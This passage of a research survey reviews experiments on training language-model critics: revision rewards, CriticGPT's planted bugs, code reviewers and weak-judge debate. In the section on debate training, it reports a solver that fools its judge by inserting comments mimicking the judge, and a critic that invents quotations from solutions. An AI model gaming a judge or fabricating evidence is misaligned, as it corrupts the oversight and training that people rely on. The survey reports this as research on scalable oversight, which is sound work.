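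A 7-billion-parameter critic improved Qwen2.5-72B's answers much less. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3% on 500 MATH questions, a gain of about six questions, and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. The critic's verdicts on TheoremQA were right 46.6% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% for the other trained critics. But a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 79% of the time, because the generator got that share of the questions wrong. The other critics scored about the same as one that approved every answer.

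Another TheoremQA result shows how easily the benefit of a second attempt can be mistaken for the effect of good criticism. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the generator and a critic given only supervised training, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.8%. The critic's verdicts were right only 24.4% of the time, so it probably did not cause most of that gain. Critique-RL raised accuracy only slightly more, to 30.4%.

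### Filtering answers and revising them

A critic that judges answers accurately can also be useful without any revision. The generator answers a question many times, the critic discards the answers it marks as wrong, and a vote among the rest selects the final answer.

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. It built critics from two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-14B and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length (R1-14B in the table). The critic gets 1 point for a correct verdict. If it correctly rejects a wrong answer, it also gets a weight λ times the share of eight revisions that are correct. To save computation, Tang and colleagues set λ to 0 for the first 600 training steps, so those steps required no revisions, and to 1 for the last 300.

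Each critic worked with the model it came from. In the revision tests, the generator revised only the answers that the critic had rejected.

| Generator and test | One answer | After one revision | Plain vote | Vote after filtering | Answers per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME25 | 14.4% | 21.2% | 23.3% | 24.4% | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 55.7% | 53.6% | 59.2% | 16 |
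| R1-14B, AIME25 | 49.1% | 56.3% | 62.0% | 68.1% | 64 |
| R1-14B, OlympiadBench | 77.7% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 84.7% | 16 |
| R1-14B, GPQA | 58.7% | 59.3% | 61.6% | 65.1% | 16 |

Revision helped the weaker generator most. On OlympiadBench, one revision of a Qwen2.5-14B answer beat a vote among 16 answers. For the reasoning model, voting was more accurate than revision on all three tests, though it used far more answers. On AIME25, a vote among only eight answers reached 61.6%, compared with 56.3% after revision. The critiques also took a lot of compute, since the reasoning critic's average critique grew from about 3,000 tokens to 8,000 during training. On GPQA, which tests science rather than mathematics, the critic added 3.5 percentage points as a filter but only 0.6 through revision.

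Much of the improvement in revision also came from better verdicts. On AIME25, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy after revision was 19.6% when Tang and colleagues rewarded only the critic's verdicts throughout training, and 21.2% when they added the reward for revisions. The revision reward accounts for 1.6 of the 6.8 points gained. For the reasoning model, it added only 1.2 points on AIME25 and slightly lowered the results on AIME24 and OlympiadBench.

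However, accurate verdicts alone barely improved the revisions. Before reinforcement learning, supervised training had raised the Qwen critic's accuracy at judging AIME25 answers from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and its advice was vague or merely restated the problem. Reinforcement learning on verdicts made the critiques about seven times longer, which may be why it also improved the advice.

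Tang and colleagues then used the 14-billion-parameter reasoning critic to supervise larger models. For QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the critic improved accuracy on AIME25 by 1.5% over a plain vote among 32 answers, and by 1.1% over a vote filtered by QwQ's own critiques. Both improvements are small, less than half a problem on a test of thirty. They are evidence that a smaller critic can help select a larger model's answers, but they don't show that QwQ can use the critic's advice, because QwQ revised nothing in this test.

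### Rewards for open-ended writing

An essay has no answer key, so in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to compare each revision with the first answer. A revision scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A critique's reward, called its critique utility, is the average score of five revisions, each compared with the first answer in both orders. If the revisions win seven of the ten comparisons, tie two and lose one, the critique utility is (7 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.8.

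This training raised the average critique utility of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 critic from 75.8% to 84.3% across dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code, as judged by GPT-4. Training the same critic on a judge's preferences between critiques lowered its utility to 72.9%. Aligner-7B, which rewrites answers directly, scored 46.9% on the same tests, meaning its rewrites were slightly worse than the original answers.

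Human readers compared critiques and the resulting revisions for 200 answers, and the size of their preference for a critique was a poor guide to how much better they found the revision. They preferred critiques from the critic trained on revision improvement over those from an untrained 70-billion-parameter critic by 50.5 percentage points (wins minus losses). The margin was only 8.5 points over the critic trained on critique preferences. In both comparisons, the revisions based on its critiques won by about 20 points.

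Xi and colleagues adapted Critique-RL to news summaries by having a reward model score each summary. The trained critic raised the average score from 19.7 to 20.8, while an untrained critic raised it to 19.9. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so the critic may partly have learned what that model scores highly.

Some critics for tasks with right answers receive no reward for empty advice, to discourage it. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, treats feedback as neutral when there is no observable improvement. This approach is difficult to apply to writing because a capable generator may improve its text whatever the critique says.

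### Larger critics and larger revisers

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, argue that a critique's usefulness depends on what the reviser can do with it. They tested this on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a collection of writing assignments.

One experiment kept the first draft and the reviser the same and replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion. The other kept the draft and the critique the same and used a larger reviser. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rated the critiques and how closely each revision followed them. WritingBench's evaluator scored the texts. The table shows the range of average changes on a ten-point scale.

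| Model made larger | Rated quality of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Reviser (4 comparisons) | Same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote higher-rated critiques in all five comparisons, but the text improved only slightly. In two of the comparisons, the reviser followed the larger critic's advice less closely.

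For example, two critics commented on the same martial-arts story, in which calligraphy was meant to shape the characters and conflict. The 8-billion-parameter critic asked for a rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and the reviser mostly made these changes. The 32-billion-parameter critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated the larger model's critique higher (9.0 versus 8.3), but the reviser adopted only scattered pieces of it and scored 3.5 for following it, compared with 8.8 for following the smaller model's critique.

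Similarly, when the larger critic asked for a love poem of 12 to 14 lines with a seasonal progression, the reviser produced 17 lines with no progression. Kim and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is.

The results for larger revisers are harder to interpret. A larger model can rewrite a weak draft well without advice, and the experiment did not test revision without a critique. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model solving the task again on its own. Larger revisers also followed the critique more closely, which is better evidence that they make more use of feedback.

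### The TAIScore reward

Kim and colleagues concluded that the reward should reflect the whole exchange. Their TAIScore (short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score) comes from a judge that reads the assignment, the first draft, the critique and the revision together. The judge gives four scores from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and possible to act on;
- whether the revision follows it;
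- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique addressed;
- whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the assignment.

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, and only this score is used as the reward. The four earlier scores make the judge consider each point first. The judge is instructed to give a low final score if the text improved for reasons unrelated to the critique, and not to reward unnecessary length.

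Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a critic, using GRPO with four critiques per draft. Another copy of Qwen3-8B wrote and revised the drafts, and GPT-OSS-120B was the judge. For comparison, they trained one critic with a judge that saw only the two drafts and another with a judge that rated only the critique.

### How much the critique contributes

Ning and colleagues measured re-solving by varying the draft, whereas Kim and colleagues varied the critique and kept the draft and the reviser the same. The first drafts scored 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench. The table shows how much one revision added to that score.

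| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Critique from the TAIScore critic (8B) | +2.78 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded only for the better draft (8B) | +2.11 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded only for the critique's quality (8B) | +1.90 |
| Critique from untrained GPT-OSS-120B | +1.49 |
| The same generic advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| No critique | +0.97 |
| TAIScore critique of a different draft | +0.55 |

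About a third of the gain with the TAIScore critic would have come from asking the model to revise without a critique. The critique added the other 1.81 points. The untrained 120-billion-parameter critic added only 0.52 points beyond a revision with no critique, though it was fifteen times larger than the trained critic.

The reviser did worse with the misplaced critiques than with no critique at all, even though they came from the same critic and had the same form. The trained critic therefore cannot merely have learned a style of advice that encourages better writing, and its advice has to be about the draft being revised in order to help.

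TAIScore's advantage of 0.67 points over the critic rewarded only for the better draft may come partly from its finer scale, and not only from showing the judge the critique. TAIScore has ten possible scores, while the other critic's judge could give only three (0, 0.5 or 1). If all four revisions beat the first draft, they all earn 1 from that judge and the critic learns nothing from them, but TAIScore can still rank them.

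The experiment also doesn't report how well GPT-OSS-120B would have done the writing itself, which matters to anyone who can run that model.

### Fitting the critic to the generator

A generator's mistakes change as it learns, so a critic that suited it at first may become less useful. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a frozen critic's advice helped less and less as the agent improved. They observed this in agents that shop online, carry out household tasks in a simulator, run simulated science experiments and search for information.

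Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic and agent together. They also gave the critic more credit for improving work that was already good. If a score between 0 and 1 rises from s₀ to s₁, the critic's reward is

ln[(1 − s₀ + η)/(1 − s₁ + η)],

where η is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. With η close to zero, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about twelve times as much as one from 0.10 to 0.15. Across the four kinds of task, a 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 77.9 with this method, compared with 70.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

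Kim and colleagues also trained the two models alternately, in three rounds. In each round, they trained the critic on 2,000 prompts with the current generator. The generator then revised its drafts using the new critiques, and a judge that could not see the critiques picked out the revisions that were better than the originals. They paired these revisions with the original drafts and used 2,000 pairs to train the generator with DPO, so that its first drafts would be more like its revisions. After this training, the generator writes without the critic's help.

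| How the generator was trained | WritingBench score | Key points covered in research reports |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.33 | 71.9% |
| On revisions guided by untrained GPT-OSS-120B | 75.41 | 73.5% |
| On revisions guided by a fixed TAIScore critic | 75.96 | 75.2% |
| In alternation with the TAIScore critic | 76.72 | 76.1% |

The generators trained with a fixed critic had the same total number of prompts and pairs, so the gain from alternating did not come from more data. The critics differ much less here than in direct revision. For each critic, a judge had already picked the revisions that were improvements, which probably removed much of the bad advice.

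To test whether a critic has to suit its generator, Kim and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B as critics, each with a different model revising. They then used each critic to help train the same generator, Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B improved the generator's WritingBench score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-OSS-120B, which had not been trained as a critic, had improved the score by 3.08, so the critics trained for a different generator were less useful than a larger model without critic training.

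This ranking may reflect the models' ability as well as fit. The two other models were smaller than Qwen3-8B, and a weak reviser that can't carry out good advice gives the critic a poorer signal to learn from. A critic fitted to a different model of the same ability as Qwen3-8B would have separated the two explanations. Kim and colleagues also appear to have trained each critic only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the gaps.

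### Model judges and human readers

Nearly all the evidence on writing comes from model judges. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the TAIScore rewards and also chose the revisions used to train the generator. A critic trained this way might learn to raise that judge's scores without improving the writing. The small critic's success against GPT-OSS-120B also relied on that model's own judgments. Perhaps GPT-OSS-120B can recognise helpful advice after seeing the revision, even when it can't predict which advice will help.

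Kim and colleagues checked the rewards with a judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, which rescored 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. Among pairs of revisions that neither judge scored as tied, the judges agreed on the better one 77.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. They shared a top choice for 89.5% of the prompts, but this figure is inflated because each judge could tie several revisions for first. Yu and colleagues found that the choice of judge mattered little in their own system. Five of the six judges they tried produced critics with similar results, and only the judge with the lowest accuracy on a standard test produced a clearly worse one.

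In the stronger check, three university students compared pairs of texts written for 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system wrote which, and a majority vote decided each comparison.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Tie | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trained with TAIScore critic vs. original generator | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| Generator trained with TAIScore critic vs. one trained with GPT-OSS-120B as critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
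| Alternating training vs. fixed TAIScore critic | 36 | 8 | 5 |

These margins are too large to be chance, even with only 50 prompts. They are also larger than the automatic scores would suggest. WritingBench's evaluator put the generators trained with the TAIScore critic and with GPT-OSS-120B only 0.55 points apart, but the students preferred the TAIScore-trained generator five times as often. The small critic is therefore unlikely to have simply learned to exploit its judge.

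The students compared texts by generators that had finished training. They did not read the direct revisions from the experiment with misplaced critiques or the texts from the test of critics fitted to other generators, and they did not compare TAIScore with the simpler rewards. They also read no research reports, so the results on research reports depend entirely on model judges.

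## CriticGPT and critiques written for a judge

A critique can also go to a judge who decides whether an output is good enough, instead of to a model that will revise it. The judge may be a programmer reviewing a code change, a contractor rating answers used to train a chatbot, or, in some recent experiments, another model. A judge mainly needs to know what is wrong with the output, in enough detail to check the critique.

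AI companies are particularly interested in such critics because they train chatbots partly on human ratings. If a rater overlooks an error, the training rewards it. Research on helping people evaluate work they would struggle to evaluate alone is called scalable oversight.

### Flaws that people miss in summaries

Much of this work goes back to an experiment at OpenAI by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on human critiques of summaries. One critique, for example, pointed out that a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom when the kingdom was in a video game. People then looked for flaws in other summaries, with or without eight model-written critiques. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

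People might find more flaws only because they believe whatever the model tells them. To test this, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with the model's help. The writers considered 71% of assisted readers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted readers, so the help didn't make readers noticeably more gullible.

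Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models can detect flaws that they don't put into words. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to be flawed, and the other used the model's written critiques, with a person judging how serious the criticisms were. For summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The critiques did better on two of four artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries doesn't prove that the models had detected specific flaws, because a model might rate an answer by clues such as its writing style.

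### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to quote parts of a program and comment on what was wrong with them. Most of its training data came from the following process:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in code review.
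2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks three model critiques alongside their own description of the bug. They also rate whether each critique found the bug and whether it invented any problems.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

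Planting a bug gives the contractors a specific error to look for. Without one, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse. But planted bugs differ from the errors that models make naturally, and CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

One of the sample critiques shows both CriticGPT's value and its main weakness. The task was to open a file only if it was inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have accepted a file in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT found this security hole. It also objected that the program opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else.

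### Missed bugs and invented ones

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure they called Force Sampling Beam Search. The procedure forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting some of the code, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another comment onto each of these, and repeats until it has 28 candidate critiques. The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

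reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages,

where m sets how much length is worth. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With m = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With m = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one wins. The operator can therefore make the critic more thorough or more cautious without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing that would have meant repeating the whole training process at each setting.

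### Contractors, CriticGPT and both together

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. But both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and secondly to their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries. They also estimate that a model not trained to write critiques would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT.

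The models' advantage was smaller on naturally occurring bugs. These were ChatGPT errors that a contractor had already caught, so people could evidently find them.

| Reviewer | Thoroughness | False or trivial claims | Preferred over a contractor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% |

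Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments. They often deleted some and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing bad claims. The two preference rates are too close to show whether CriticGPT alone or the combination was better overall, but the combination made fewer false claims and was about as thorough.

CriticGPT also found problems in mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference suggests that a critic can direct people to the answers most worth rechecking. It doesn't mean that people would find four times as many errors across the whole dataset, because the 24% covers only answers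 that CriticGPT had flagged.

In the most direct test of human judgement, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors choose between a right and a wrong solution to a hard programming problem. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose and could not run any code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but used only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't find bugs this subtle. Finding more bugs in ordinary code therefore doesn't guarantee better judgements on the hardest problems.

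### What a false alarm costs

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a much more capable reviewer on every code change its own engineers proposed. In their account of it, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give a formula for when a comment is worth showing to a programmer. If p is the probability that the comment is right, the expected benefit is

p·S − V − (1 − p)·F,

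where S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking the comment, and F is the further damage from a false alarm. The benefit is positive when

p > (V + F)/(S + F).

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worth showing if it is more than 30/80 = 37.5% likely to be right. If the problem is minor and fixing it saves only 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 30/40 = 75%. So a reviewer can be useful to a programmer even if many of its warnings about serious bugs are wrong, but it should rarely comment on style.

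A programmer who recognises a false alarm loses some time but leaves the code unchanged. An automatic reviser may act on the same false alarm and break a working program, which raises the disruption rate. The same critic can therefore help a person and do harm in an automatic loop. When Saunders and colleagues had a model revise its own summaries, using critiques seemed to work better than revising without them only if the model first picked the best of several critiques. People can filter out bad critiques themselves, as the contractors who deleted CriticGPT's comments did.

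People may stop reading a reviewer's comments if too many are false alarms, and then they miss the correct warnings too. According to an OpenAI customer story, engineers at the software company Datadog had often ignored an earlier review tool because its suggestions were shallow or noisy. A judge who believes a false alarm can also reject good work.

### Code reviewers in everyday use

OpenAI's deployed reviewer is part of Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because they expected engineers to bypass a tool that raised too many. They also let the reviewer read the whole codebase and run code. GPT-5 found many important problems when it saw only the proposed change, but it also raised many false alarms. This added access helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training it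 specifically in code review improved it further.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is evidence that people found the comments worth acting on, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because programmers may follow mistaken suggestions or ignore correct ones.

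The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a revision, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, so its reviews of its own changes are closer to self-critique than to cross-model correction. When the researchers reduced the reviewer's thinking budget, its ability to find known problems declined faster on Codex's code than on human code.

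OpenAI uses a different kind of checker when it trains models to write code. That checker can use private information about the task, and its designers prefer it to catch as many errors as possible, even if it also raises false alarms, because no programmer has to read them. But if the training relied too heavily on one checker, the model being trained might learn to write overly cautious code that passes the checker but frustrates users.

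Besides false alarms, users encounter incomplete AI comments. These were the most frequent complaint in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers in which 54% encountered them at least half the time. More than half of the developers gave their AI reviewers instructions specific to a team or codebase to make the comments more precise.

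Companies also have to decide which code changes people should still read. At Meta, code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that automatically reviews and accepts some of the less risky changes and sends riskier ones to people. No person checks the accepted changes for problems the system missed.

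### A strong critic and a weaker judge

Human judges are expensive and slow, so researchers have also tested whether a critique helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer a question and a second copy of it agree or disagree, with reasons. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the answer was right. In some runs, the two copies also exchanged rebuttals before the verdict.

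The tasks came from competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that test logical reasoning. In a longer write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the researchers added mathematics. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. In one test, a judge that approved every answer would have been right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would have been 0.378.

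| Critic and judge | Task | Judge sees only the answer | Answer and critique | Answer, critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
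| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The critique clearly helped in the first four rows and made little difference in the others. Rebuttals brought no notable improvement in any row. Elasky and colleagues count five successes, including GPT-OSS in mathematics, because their main baseline was a judge that had also read the generator's defence of its own answer. That defence lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 0.750 to 0.682. Debate raised it to 0.746, no better than when the judge read only the answer.

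A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, since a one-sided defence makes judges approve more answers. The researchers replied by reporting plain accuracy, which showed smaller but significant gains over the same baseline. Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points on each logic pairing and, for the larger Qwen pair, by 7.6 points on code and 2.5 on mathematics. A simpler judging prompt halved the macro-F1 gain on code.

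In the code and logic experiments, the critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The judges that improved nearly always did some checking of their own. By contrast, GPT-OSS-20B did its own checking in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also read a critique. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61% to 25%. These two judges were also about as good as their critics at classifying answers, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two conditions.

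Two examples from an earlier version of Elasky and colleagues' post illustrate the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number, s. The program rejected only values of s below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge accepted the program at first. After the critic pointed out the error, the judge worked through the case of n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program. In the other example, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when n = 0, but GPT-OSS-20B dismissed the warning by describing a special case for n = 0 that did not exist in the code.

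Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic's verdict. With the critique, they scored within 3 percentage points of the critic. In a check on the two Qwen pairs and GPT-OSS, all three judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Some drop is expected because the critic tends to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted its verdicts without scrutiny. If so, someone who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly, without a judge. A judge is more useful when the critic might be biased or dishonest, but these experiments did not test that because the critic was free to agree and had no incentive to mislead.

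### Critics rewarded for persuading the judge

A critic rewarded for winning arguments does have that incentive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether to accept each solution. If six votes were in favour, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

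Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 77.3% when the training used the true answers. Rebuttals did not help with the ordinary judge, in line with Elasky and colleagues' results, but they did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words.

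The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and used capital letters for emphasis. In early experiments with no word limit, the critic won almost every argument by writing longer critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

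## When a weaker model critiques a stronger one

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a weaker model had to give a verdict on a stronger model's answer and often needed a strong critic's help. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an easier task for the weaker model, in which it only criticises the answer and the stronger model decides what to do about the criticism.

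Some researchers study weaker critics with the supervision of very capable AI systems in mind. In research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies how much a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor, the weak model usually supplies labels, preferences or final judgements. If the task is beyond the weak model, many of these will be wrong, and the strong model may learn the errors.

Jin and colleagues argue that a weaker model can give useful criticism without knowing the answer, finding every error or planning the repair. It can flag a missing condition or incomplete reasoning, or suggest checking a boundary case. The stronger model may already be able to solve the problem, and a general remark can be enough to help it do so. In their view, the critique only has to avoid misdirecting the stronger model.

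This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will also raise doubts about right ones. Its advice is harmless only if the strong model can check those doubts and dismiss them, so the proposal moves much of the judging to the strong model.

### Tests with unchanged models

Jin and colleagues first tested the idea without training the strong model. The strong model answered a question, the weak model wrote a critique, and the strong model read both and wrote a new answer. They ran this sequence, which they call a chain, up to 16 times per question. The table compares the final answers with the same number of answers from the strong model alone. When there is more than one attempt, a question counts as solved if any answer is right.

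| Test | Strong model and critic | 1 attempt, alone | 1 attempt, with critic | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4 (14B), Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 50.51% | 51.99% | 83.84% | 90.40% |
| IFEval | Phi-4 (14B), Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 61.61% | 72.11% | 77.82% | 90.76% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.67% | 75.00% | 86.67% | 90.00% |

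With one attempt, only the IFEval gain is large. The GPQA gain is about three questions out of 198, and the AIME gain is two problems out of 60. IFEval tests whether a reply obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A small model can notice that a keyword is missing even if it couldn't have written a better reply, so a weak critic has the best chance of helping on IFEval.

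The GPQA gain grew from 1.5 percentage points at one attempt to 6.6 at sixteen, perhaps because the answers became more varied. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one about 99% of the time. More varied answers therefore raise the score at 16 attempts, even if no single answer becomes more likely to be right.

### How much the critique contributes

Each chain calls the strong model twice, once to answer and once to revise, but the baseline calls it only once per attempt. The next table rearranges the same results by number of calls to the strong model. In each pair, the first figure is for the strong model alone and the second is for the strong model with the critic.

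| Calls to the strong model | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.12% / 51.99% | 67.99% / 72.11% | 81.67% / 75.00% |
| 4 | 74.75% / 66.67% | 72.33% / 79.71% | 81.67% / 81.67% |
| 8 | 81.31% / 77.27% | 75.53% / 84.64% | 83.33% / 81.67% |
| 16 | 83.84% / 86.36% | 77.82% / 88.05% | 86.67% / 85.00% |

By this count, the critic helped on GPQA only at 16 calls and never helped on AIME. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the critic, because the strong model alone produces twice as many final answers and the score assumes that someone can pick out a right one. However, it doesn't count the weak model's own calls. The critic still clearly helped on IFEval. Two chains, which take four strong-model calls, solved more tasks than 16 answers from Phi-4 alone, so revision did more than repeated sampling.

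The second pass might have helped even without a critique. Jin and colleagues did not run the control for this, in which the strong model revises its answer without one. Their closest test used a single critique per question to revise all the first answers to that question, so the critique was usually about a different answer from the one being revised. They either picked this critique at random or, where one existed, picked one that had turned a wrong answer right (the "best") or a right answer wrong (the "worst"). The results at 16 attempts were as follows.

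| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.84% | 77.82% |
| Written for the answer under revision | 90.40% | 90.76% |
| Best, reused | 92.42% | 90.94% |
| Random, reused | 87.37% | 88.54% |
| Worst, reused | 83.33% | 87.99% |

On IFEval, the random critique kept 83% of the gain and even the worst one kept 79%, so most of the improvement did not depend on what the critic had written about the specific answer. Phi-4 may have reread the instructions and fixed its own mistakes. But a reused critique is still about the same question, so it may repeat an instruction that Phi-4 had overlooked. The test can't separate the effect of rereading from that of being reminded.

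The content of the critique mattered more on GPQA, where the random critique kept about half of the gain and the worst kept none. Jin and colleagues conclude that a good critique contains guidance that carries over from one answer to another. But they chose the best critiques by checking which ones had led to right answers, which a user can't do, and a critique chosen this way may simply name the right option.

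With a single chain there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst conditions should give nearly the same result, but on IFEval they ranged from 68.29% to 73.81%. Either repeated runs differ by several points or the selection drew on more chains than the paper describes. In both cases, small differences between the conditions mean little.

Other experiments also suggest that strong models need little from the critique itself. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a particular misconception, then gave them feedback. The stronger models mostly produced the right answer whether the feedback addressed the misconception, was irrelevant to it or was generic, which suggests that they were solving the problem again.

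Yu and colleagues included revision without a critique as one of their baselines. For answers by Llama-3-70B, critics trained on the results of revision beat this baseline, but critics trained on a judge's preferences between critiques did worse than it.

### On-policy critique distillation

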